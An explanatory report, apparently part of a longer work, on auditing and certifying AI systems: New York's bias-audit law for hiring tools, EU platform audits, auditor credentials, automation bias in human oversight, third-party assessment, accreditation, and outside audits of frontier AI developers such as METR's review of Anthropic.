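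Supporters of disclosure without a threshold can reasonably reply that other laws already prohibit discrimination in hiring. The four-fifths rule is also only a rule of thumb, so a fair tool might fail a fixed limit if its pool of applicants is unusual. They argue that publishing audit results lets job seekers avoid doubtful tools and puts pressure on suppliers to improve them. This works only if employers publish the results and applicants can find and understand them.

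### How many employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list that combined recruiters of Cornell graduates, leading providers of internships and employers already known to have published an audit. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023.

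The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. However, the list included employers already known to have published audits, so the share among ordinary employers may be even lower than the 5% in the study.

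The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no automated tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might have hidden the audit where no student found it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

The main cause is the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a screening system's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same system but gives the score 30% and the interview 40% does not. Applicants cannot see these weights, and recruiters may not apply them consistently.

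Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360, a legal news service, that employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not cover them.

The city could have kept its narrow definition and still required employers to declare each tool they consider exempt, with their reasons, so that outsiders would know which employers to question. The definition itself has some justification. The city narrowed its first draft to focus on tools that strongly influence decisions, and auditing every minor recruitment aid each year would be expensive. Wright and colleagues also acknowledge that regulators often leave companies to decide whether a rule applies to them.

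Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A year of violations at $1,500 a day would cost $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

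They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had counted only nine such ratios among 386. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. An audit that includes every category in the city's example reports 23 ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and were scattered at random, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one. Reports that "most audits" or "few ratios" fall below the threshold could therefore lead readers to opposite conclusions from similar data.

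Even the definition of the ratio was hard to apply. The group with the highest selection rate is the standard of comparison, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose that, besides the 200 men and 200 women in the running example, another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women whom the system rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 300 = 13%. If all were women whom it shortlisted, the rate would be 140 / 300 = 47%. With the men's rate at 30%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56.

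Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected, which the law does not require.

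Test data also caused difficulties, although only 16% of the reports used them. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, which cannot be used to assess how a tool treats real applicants. When data are pooled from several employers, the combined ratio may be 0.9 even if one employer's ratio is 0.6, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

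The auditor's access to the tool is also uncertain. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer must arrange the audit, but the supplier usually holds the model and its training data. An auditor with only a table of results can calculate impact ratios but cannot determine why women scored lower. Independent evaluators of frontier AI developers face similar limits. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a secure connection through which auditors could run any test without seeing the supplier's trade secrets.

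The city had a practical reason to regulate employers, because it has authority over companies that hire in New York but not over software firms elsewhere. It let employers pool data because an employer new to a tool has none of its own. Each choice solved a problem, but together they made it harder to learn anything about a particular employer.

### Enforcement since 2023

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review calling the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

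The Comptroller's staff called the city's complaint line to test it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law. Applicants may also fail to complain because they do not know that a tool rejected them.

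The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting carries out such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. The large difference suggests that officials need detailed instructions as well as more staff. The review covered only companies with published audits, so it provides little evidence about employers that published none.

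The department said that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because relying on complaints makes evidence difficult to collect. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better tracking of complaints and more use of technical experts. However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

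Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and companies should list their automated hiring tools in case it investigates. These changes address the shortage of resources, but employers can still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

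Other states have chosen different rules. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois has prohibited the use of AI with discriminatory effects in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI. From October 2027, Connecticut's new law will require notices but no bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's bias tests when judging a discrimination claim. This could encourage employers to test their tools, whereas in New York a published audit may mainly help people who sue the employer.

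### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company meets its duties under the Act, many of which concern the algorithms that recommend or remove content. The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, and the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

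| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, by designation |
| Criteria | Formulas without a limit | Legal duties, some of them broad |
| Auditor's access | Not specified | All relevant data and premises |
| Conclusion | Rates and ratios | An opinion with reasonable assurance |
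| After a poor result | No required correction | Recommendations, which the company must follow or explain why not |

A platform audit is a conformity assessment, because the auditor checks the company against stated requirements and reaches a conclusion. In ISO/IEC terms, a positive opinion is a third-party attestation, although it comes with no certificate or mark. The Act also deals with two weaknesses of the New York law. First, a platform reports its own number of users, but the Commission decides whether to designate it. Second, the company must answer the auditor's questions, and an auditor who could not examine something must explain why in the report.

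The criteria are less settled. A platform must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. One auditor might accept a written policy and staff training as evidence that a video service has reduced the risk to children. Another might set up test accounts for 13-year-olds and count the harmful videos the algorithm recommends. Both could call their work reasonable assurance, yet reach different opinions about the same service. The level of assurance describes how sure the auditor is that the company meets the criteria, however vague those criteria are.

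Broad duties can be justified because a video service and an online shop create different risks, and a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant would turn each duty into specific criteria before the audit begins and publish them with the opinion. If the company's own benchmarks serve as those criteria, a lenient benchmark can produce a positive opinion, much as a supplier of screening software can set itself an easy target under ISO/IEC 42001. New York, by contrast, has a precise formula but no agreement on what result is acceptable.

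## Certification of persons who work with AI

When the criteria for an audit are vague, the result depends heavily on the auditor's competence. Clients can rarely judge that competence, so some look for an auditor who is personally certified. Certification bodies offer such certificates to people who audit AI management systems, apply ethical criteria to AI products or manage a company's use of AI. They could also certify recruiters who review job applications ranked by an AI system.

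### A defined job and an examination

ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for bodies that certify people. Its third edition, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2026), defines the scope of a certificate as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the holder can perform competently, so "works well with AI" would be too vague. The standard distinguishes competence, the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, from qualification, which is demonstrated education, training or work experience. A recruiter with a statistics degree and ten years in personnel is well qualified but may still not notice that an AI system undervalues applicants with career gaps.

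A scheme starts with an analysis of the job. Scheme developers identify the tasks, the competence each task needs and any prerequisites, according to *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the Irish accreditation body INAB. They then match the examination to these and decide how often holders must renew their certification. For the recruiter, the tasks might include interpreting a score, recognising a doubtful one, overruling it and recording why.

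The examination can be written, oral, practical or based on observation. It has to be independent of any training, because a body that sells courses has a financial reason to pass the people who bought them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the draft third edition, allows one organisation to both train and certify people but treats this as a threat to impartiality. The organisation may not suggest that its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, or insist on that course when an equivalent exists elsewhere. Trainers may not examine their own students unless the body can show how it controls the conflict of interest.

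A person remains certified only while she meets the requirements. The certification body may monitor her performance during the certificate's term, and recertification then confirms that she is still competent. This matters for AI work because a recruiter who learned to check one version of a system may not know the weaknesses of the next.

### Course certificates, licences and professions

Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certification body assesses a candidate's competence, regardless of how the candidate acquired it. A course certificate, by contrast, shows that someone attended a course or passed a test on what it taught. It usually has no expiry date, and the trainer does not check later whether the holder can still do the work.

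A licence is a legal permission. Even a skilled pilot may not fly passengers without one, but anyone may audit an AI management system without a personal certificate unless a law, client or employer requires one. Members of a profession accept a shared code of conduct, and their professional body can discipline or expel them. Certification bodies may also require a code of ethics, but under the ISO/IEC draft they may not require association membership for certification.

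### The main credentials for AI work

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* and TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* describe certificates for people who lead audits of AI management systems. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. According to IAPP's *Certification*, it covers foundational knowledge of AI systems, their impacts and the relevant laws. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, sets out the conditions for its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in *How to get AAIA certified*. IEEE certifies professionals in the ethics framework it also uses for its product scheme.

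| Credential | Object | Prerequisites | Examination | Renewal | Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECB Lead Auditor | Leading ISO/IEC 42001 audits | Five years' work, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audits | 80 multiple-choice questions in three hours; pass mark 70% | Every three years, with 90 hours of professional development | Yes, by UKAS |
| TRECCERT Lead Auditor | Leading ISO/IEC 42001 audits | Five years' work, including two in the field, and audit experience | Pass mark 60% | Recertification required | Yes, by ANAB |
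| IAPP AIGP | Knowledge of AI governance | None | Examination on the IAPP's body of knowledge | Continuing education and an annual fee | Not on the IAPP's list |
| ISACA AAIA | Auditing AI | ISACA's CISA certificate, or a listed audit or accounting credential with a focus on IT | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | Ten hours of AI education a year | Unconfirmed by ISACA |
| IEEE CertifAIEd Professional | Applying IEEE's AI ethics framework | One year's experience of using AI at work, and a preparation course | Examination after the course | Every three years | None stated by IEEE |

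Accreditation of these schemes is recent. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, had accredited its lead auditor and lead implementer schemes since 18 August 2026. TRECCERT reports that ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited its two schemes. PECB claims to be the first body that UKAS accredited for such certificates, while TRECCERT makes the broader claim that its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme for persons was the first accredited by any national accreditation body. Both claims can be true only if ANAB accredited TRECCERT before 18 August 2026.

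Other accreditation claims need checking. In *Certified AI Governance Professional*, the training company QA calls the AIGP "the world's first accredited AI governance credential", but IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* names only four credentials, all in privacy. The American occupational database O*NET OnLine lists the AAIA as accredited by ANSI, but ISACA does not mention this in its own requirements. An employer can settle such questions by checking the accreditation body's schedule, which lists the schemes it has assessed.

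A body's accreditation does not necessarily cover every certificate it sells. PECB's 2026 announcement names only the lead auditor and lead implementer schemes, but PECB also awards the title of Provisional Auditor to people who pass the lead auditor examination but have no professional or audit experience. Titles can also mislead, since CertiProf's *ISO/IEC 42001* offers a "Lead Auditor" certificate without requiring experience as a lead auditor.

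Even an accredited examination may test only part of the job. Of PECB's 80 questions, 60 concern audit methods and 20 concern AI and the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. A candidate needs 56 correct answers, so she could in theory pass without answering any of the 20 AI questions correctly. This is unlikely, because many questions about an AI audit presumably assume some knowledge of AI. PECB checks practical experience through a CV and references but does not watch the candidate conduct an audit. Multiple-choice questions can be marked consistently, but they are a poor way to test whether someone will notice flaws in the design of a supplier's bias test.

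Candidates for IEEE certification have to pay for a preparation course as well as the examination. With the self-study course, the total is $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for others. A body that wanted accreditation would have to consider whether candidates with equivalent training could skip the course, though the fee does not show that the examination is weak.

A stronger test of all these credentials would be to give certified and uncertified auditors the same records, containing known faults, and count how many faults each group finds. The two groups might find very different numbers, as the city's and the Comptroller's reviewers did in New York.

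### Why a person cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 42001

A CV that describes its owner as "ISO 42001 certified" is almost always wrong. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that what is assessed under the standard is a management system. The requirements include an AI policy, internal audits and reviews by top management, and a person cannot meet them just by knowing about them. A sole trader who develops a screening tool could have a management system certified, but the certificate would cover how the business works, not the owner's understanding of AI.

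A lead auditor's certificate attests that the holder can audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It does not entitle the holder to certify a supplier, and the certification body that employs the holder must still check their competence under ISO/IEC 42006. PECB's schemes concern AI management systems, and a holder may never have tested a model. PECB's description of its certificates as covering people who audit "AI systems" is therefore imprecise.

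### The UK's plan for an AI assurance profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes competence as an industry-wide problem in AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. It counts more than 524 companies in the UK that offer AI assurance and estimates that they employ 12,500 people. Firms reported struggling to find staff with combined knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. They trained auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

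Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors also need to judge a system's effects on society. Governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex models. A single certificate for "AI auditors" would therefore have to be either broad and shallow or divided into specialisms. The government found that there was no clear route into the occupation, that the quality of existing certificates was hard to establish, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued one. PECB's accreditation in August 2026 filled part of that gap.

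The government considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged the market too immature for either to bring its full benefits. It chose to build a profession first, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The roadmap describes professional certification as a chance for people to develop their knowledge, which in ISO/IEC terms is closer to training than to certification.

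Its order of work makes sense, because an examiner cannot test competence that nobody has defined. But the immaturity that held back the other two options also affects this one. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Even an honest, well-trained auditor will reach bad conclusions with a bad metric. Supporters of a profession can answer that, until experts agree on better methods, clients depend even more on auditors who recognise and reject bad metrics.

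In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 9 June 2026). BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the founding members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). They have an initial term of one year to write the code and the skills framework and to map the information that assurance firms need from their clients. In September the deputy president of BCS was still calling for AI to become a profession (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026).

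### Could a certificate show that a recruiter oversees the system effectively?

The UK plan concerns professional AI assessors. Far more people, including the recruiter, use AI output in their work. Employers may point to her as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, so it would be useful to know whether she can find those mistakes.

An examiner could give a recruiter a set of job applications with the AI system's scores, some of them deliberately wrong. Suppose the scheme requires her to catch at least 80% of such errors. If she finds all 14 planted errors, the examiner can conclude with 95% confidence that she meets the requirement, because a recruiter who catches exactly 80% of errors would find all 14 only 4% of the time. Even a good recruiter who catches 95% of errors has only a 49% chance of finding all 14. The set also needs plenty of correct scores, because otherwise a recruiter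 who distrusts every score would pass.

Experiments give reason to doubt that people catch such errors unaided. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

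Training can help with some errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people who monitored automated systems alone and in pairs, under different instructions. Training about the tendency to over-rely on automation reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed a problem the system had failed to report. Many of the recruiter's errors would be of the second kind, because a system gives no warning when it ranks a good applicant too low.

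How people train also matters. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though even they did not check it completely. The sample was small, but the result supports using practical exercises rather than lectures in a course on screening software.

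Medical studies suggest that neither training nor experience is enough to stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy, while those whose advice was wrong in half the cases scored 73%. The study had no untrained group, so it does not measure how much the training helped. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. When it was correct, both groups were right about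 80% of the time. A certification scheme that requires experience would therefore select better overseers, but many of them would still follow bad advice.

These results make a practical examination more valuable than a course certificate, because the examination tests whether the recruiter finds errors, while the certificate shows only that she completed the training. But she knows that the examination contains planted errors. At work, she may see one wrong score in a hundred, with a manager waiting for the shortlist. If the examination allows five minutes for each application and her employer allows one, the employer can learn little from her result about her daily work.

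Monitoring at work would provide better evidence. The employer could slip test applications with known errors into the recruiter's workload, much as airports project images of weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens. It could include some from below the cut-off, which she might not normally read, and record how often she corrected the score. The certification body could use these records for surveillance, but the results would depend on the system and her working conditions as well as on the recruiter herself. If she did badly, the employer would have to find out whether she needed more training, more time or permission to overrule the system.

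## Self-declaration, independent assessment and accreditation

An employer can plant test applications in its own recruiter's workload, but it has far less opportunity to check the supplier of its screening system. It can accept the supplier's declaration that the system meets the requirements, or ask an independent body to assess the system. Independent assessment costs more and takes longer, so it is worthwhile only if it provides information that a declaration would not.

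### The economic argument and its weak points

The usual argument for independent assessment assumes that buyers cannot see a product's quality, that suppliers gain by overstating it, that an outsider can detect the overstatement, and that the outsider will report it.

If buyers cannot tell good products from poor ones, the good ones may disappear. Suppose half the screening systems on the market are worth €100,000 a year to an employer and the other half €40,000. An employer who cannot tell which is which will pay at most the average, €70,000. If a good system costs €80,000 a year to provide, its supplier stops selling it and only poor systems remain. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970, using used cars as his example. A credible certificate would let the supplier of a good system charge up to €100,000, so it could pay up to €20,000 a year for certification.

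Employers can run a trial, ask other customers or insist on a refund clause. These methods reveal slow service or a useless shortlist, but they rarely reveal wrongful rejections, because the employer never meets the rejected applicants. An employer that is happy with its shortlist also has little reason to pay for a fairer system. If certification is left to the market, it may therefore cover what buyers care about and neglect the harm to applicants.

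Suppliers do not always gain by exaggerating, because a customer can sue over a false statement and a supplier that hopes to renew its contracts for ten years has a reputation to lose. These restraints are weaker when errors stay hidden. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely shows whether an AI developer has softened or withheld negative findings. Even honest people judge their own work generously. Autischer and colleagues, for example, accepted 55% accuracy on blurred images although they had set a minimum of 60%.

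An outsider can detect an overstatement only with enough access, expertise and time. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on publicly available information and products. The people who understand a system best often work for its developer. Cost is a particular problem for small suppliers. A €30,000 assessment adds €1,500 per customer for a supplier with 20 customers, but only €15 for one with 2,000. If the supplier releases a new version every three weeks and an assessment takes four, the report will cover a version that has already been replaced.

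These difficulties strengthen the case for self-declaration backed by penalties, which EU law relies on for many products, including some high-risk AI systems. Suppose a supplier gains €1 million by making a false declaration and the authorities detect one false declaration in ten. A fine above €10 million would remove the incentive to lie. But a supplier with assets of only €4 million cannot pay such a fine, so its expected loss is €400,000, which is less than it gains by lying. Self-declaration therefore works best when faults are discovered quickly and the supplier can pay for the damage. It suits phone chargers better than systems that screen applicants, because an overheating charger is easier to notice than the rejection of a good applicant.

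### The Gujarat experiment

Companies usually choose and pay their own assessors, who may get more work by being lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Private firms audited the plants in the study, measuring pollution on three visits a year. The rules included many safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)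 for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
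- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Auditors reported that 93% of the plants that stayed under the old system met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors also chose false figures that fell just below the limit. They placed 73% of the plants at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

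Under the new system, the share of false reports fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for serious violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

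The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. Non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy brought a further improvement. The package did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

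The owner of a scheme for screening systems could copy this design by assigning certification bodies at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating one in five of their tests. Suppose one body issues 50 certificates a year and five of them rest on false results. If the owner repeats the tests behind ten randomly chosen certificates, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. But a repeat test exposes dishonesty only if both assessors measure the same thing. Gujarat's regulator could assume this for air and water samples. Random assignment also prevents suppliers from choosing a specialist, which is a drawback while few assessors know both recruitment and machine learning.

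### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its assessor, whereas in Gujarat many auditors themselves hid violations or did not look for them. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company's quality system as EU law required. It visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

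One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

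The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation partly closed the gap by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices. Manufacturers can no longer prepare for every visit, although they can still cheat between visits.

Software makes this kind of substitution even easier, which is another reason to test the live screening service through an ordinary customer account.

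### Who assesses the assessors

Accreditation adds another level of control. An accreditation body examines an assessor's procedures, staff and safeguards against bias, and watches some of its assessments.

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. A laboratory in Germany could then test the screening system, and a Japanese customer could rely on the result without paying for another test. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to accept foreign results only "whenever possible", so Kuch and Kirmes go too far when they write that accreditation ensures recognition among members.

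Assessors pay for their accreditation, so accreditation bodies can face the same conflict of interest as the assessors. The EU limits this conflict by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the others. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete for clients. Peer evaluation among accreditation bodies also creates mixed incentives. Evaluators have a reason to be strict, because a lenient member lowers the value of everyone's accreditations, but they may also go easy on colleagues who will later evaluate them.

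There is little evidence that accreditation works. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's accreditation body, explain its purpose but give no data on how often accredited assessors make mistakes. The Gujarat auditors were officially certified and TÜV Rheinland was officially designated, which shows that approving an assessor's qualifications and procedures is not enough to prevent failures. These cases do not show that accreditation is useless, because certification by Gujarat's regulator was a different process and nobody knows how many failures such controls prevent.

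Proficiency tests provide more direct evidence. Several laboratories analyse identical samples, and the organiser compares their results. Such a test can expose incompetence, but a dishonest laboratory will take special care with a sample it recognises as a test. For AI, the organiser could send several laboratories the same screening system and the same definition of a wrongful rejection.

The risk of losing their reputation also disciplines auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the American advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites as an example Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the fear of ruin had not stopped Andersen from approving them. In 2002, the US Congress created an oversight body for the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a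 similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation.

### Assurance levels for the most capable models

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of companies that develop frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Few agreed requirements exist for these companies. Auditors would verify each company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone else uses it.

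The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable |
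| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of models, internal records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
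| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that customers are using the model the auditor examined. The latter check would address the kind of substitution PIP practised. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments soon.

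As under ISAE 3000, the levels describe the strength of the evidence, so an AAL-4 audit could confirm with great confidence that a company follows a weak policy. The researchers would let the audited company pay for audits at the two lower levels, but require another source of money from AAL-3 upwards. AAL-2 auditors would have to disclose their terms, draw income from several sources and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. The Gujarat safeguards, which also limited repeated work for one client, failed. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they might benefit if audits became common.

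### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out one of the most extensive outside assessments of a frontier developer. It studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

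METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

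Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

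A redacted assessment can still have value. Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential, but they work under common standards, and an oversight body can inspect their files. METR had no comparable oversight body. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, which would let someone outside the assessment team judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions. This would be particularly useful here because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

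METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

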